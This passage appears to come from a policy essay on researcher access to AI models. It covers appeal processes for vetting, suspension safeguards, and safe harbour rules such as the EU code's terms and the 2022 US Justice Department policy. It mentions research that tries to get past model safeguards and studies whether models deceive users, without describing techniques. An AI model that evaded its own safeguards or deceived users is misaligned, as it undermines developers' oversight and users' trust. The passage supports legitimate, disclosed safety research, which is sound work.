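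Rejected researchers should get written reasons and a way to appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision. For the riskier tiers, a successful appeal should require new evidence, such as a reference the first reviewer didn't contact or a security problem the applicant has since fixed, because a second review of the same evidence can admit a higher proportion of dangerous applicants than the first. In the earlier example, vetting rejected 99 honest applicants and eight dangerous ones. If all of them appealed and another reviewer applied the same test with the same error rates, about 89 honest researchers and one or two dangerous ones would get in. That is around 56 honest researchers for each dangerous one, compared with about 446 in the group that passed the first time.

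Researchers who lose access halfway through a project need a way to appeal too. The developer should be able to suspend an account at once if it suspects misuse, but it should explain the suspension within a few days and preserve the researcher's tuned models and results while someone else reviews the decision. A safety project can take months, so a wrongful suspension that lasts a month may ruin it even if the researcher wins the appeal.

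### Protection for good-faith research

Many researchers will never apply to a programme. They find problems through ordinary accounts, often by doing things the terms of service forbid, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards. A company could close their accounts or sue them. A safe harbour is a promise not to do either to people who follow stated rules. It has to cover both, because a promise not to sue is little use to someone who can no longer reach the model.

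The EU code provides a safe harbour for independent evaluators who receive access after a model's release. Companies that sign agree not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for their tests or for publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's private data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The code also calls for companies to publish their criteria for granting this access, so that a rejected researcher has a basis for appeal.

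Those conditions are a good starting point for other researchers too. They protect a student who shows that a filter fails and reports it privately first, but not someone who uses the same failure to write working malware for sale. In the difficult cases between these, a researcher may have to produce some dangerous output to prove that a safeguard doesn't work, so the rules should specify how much is enough and how to store it.

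In the United States, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors in 2022 not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research. This policy helps researchers who study flaws that resemble ordinary security problems, but it less clearly covers those who study whether a model deceives its users. It also doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. Developers can remove much of that uncertainty by writing a safe harbour into the terms of every access tier, including the public one.
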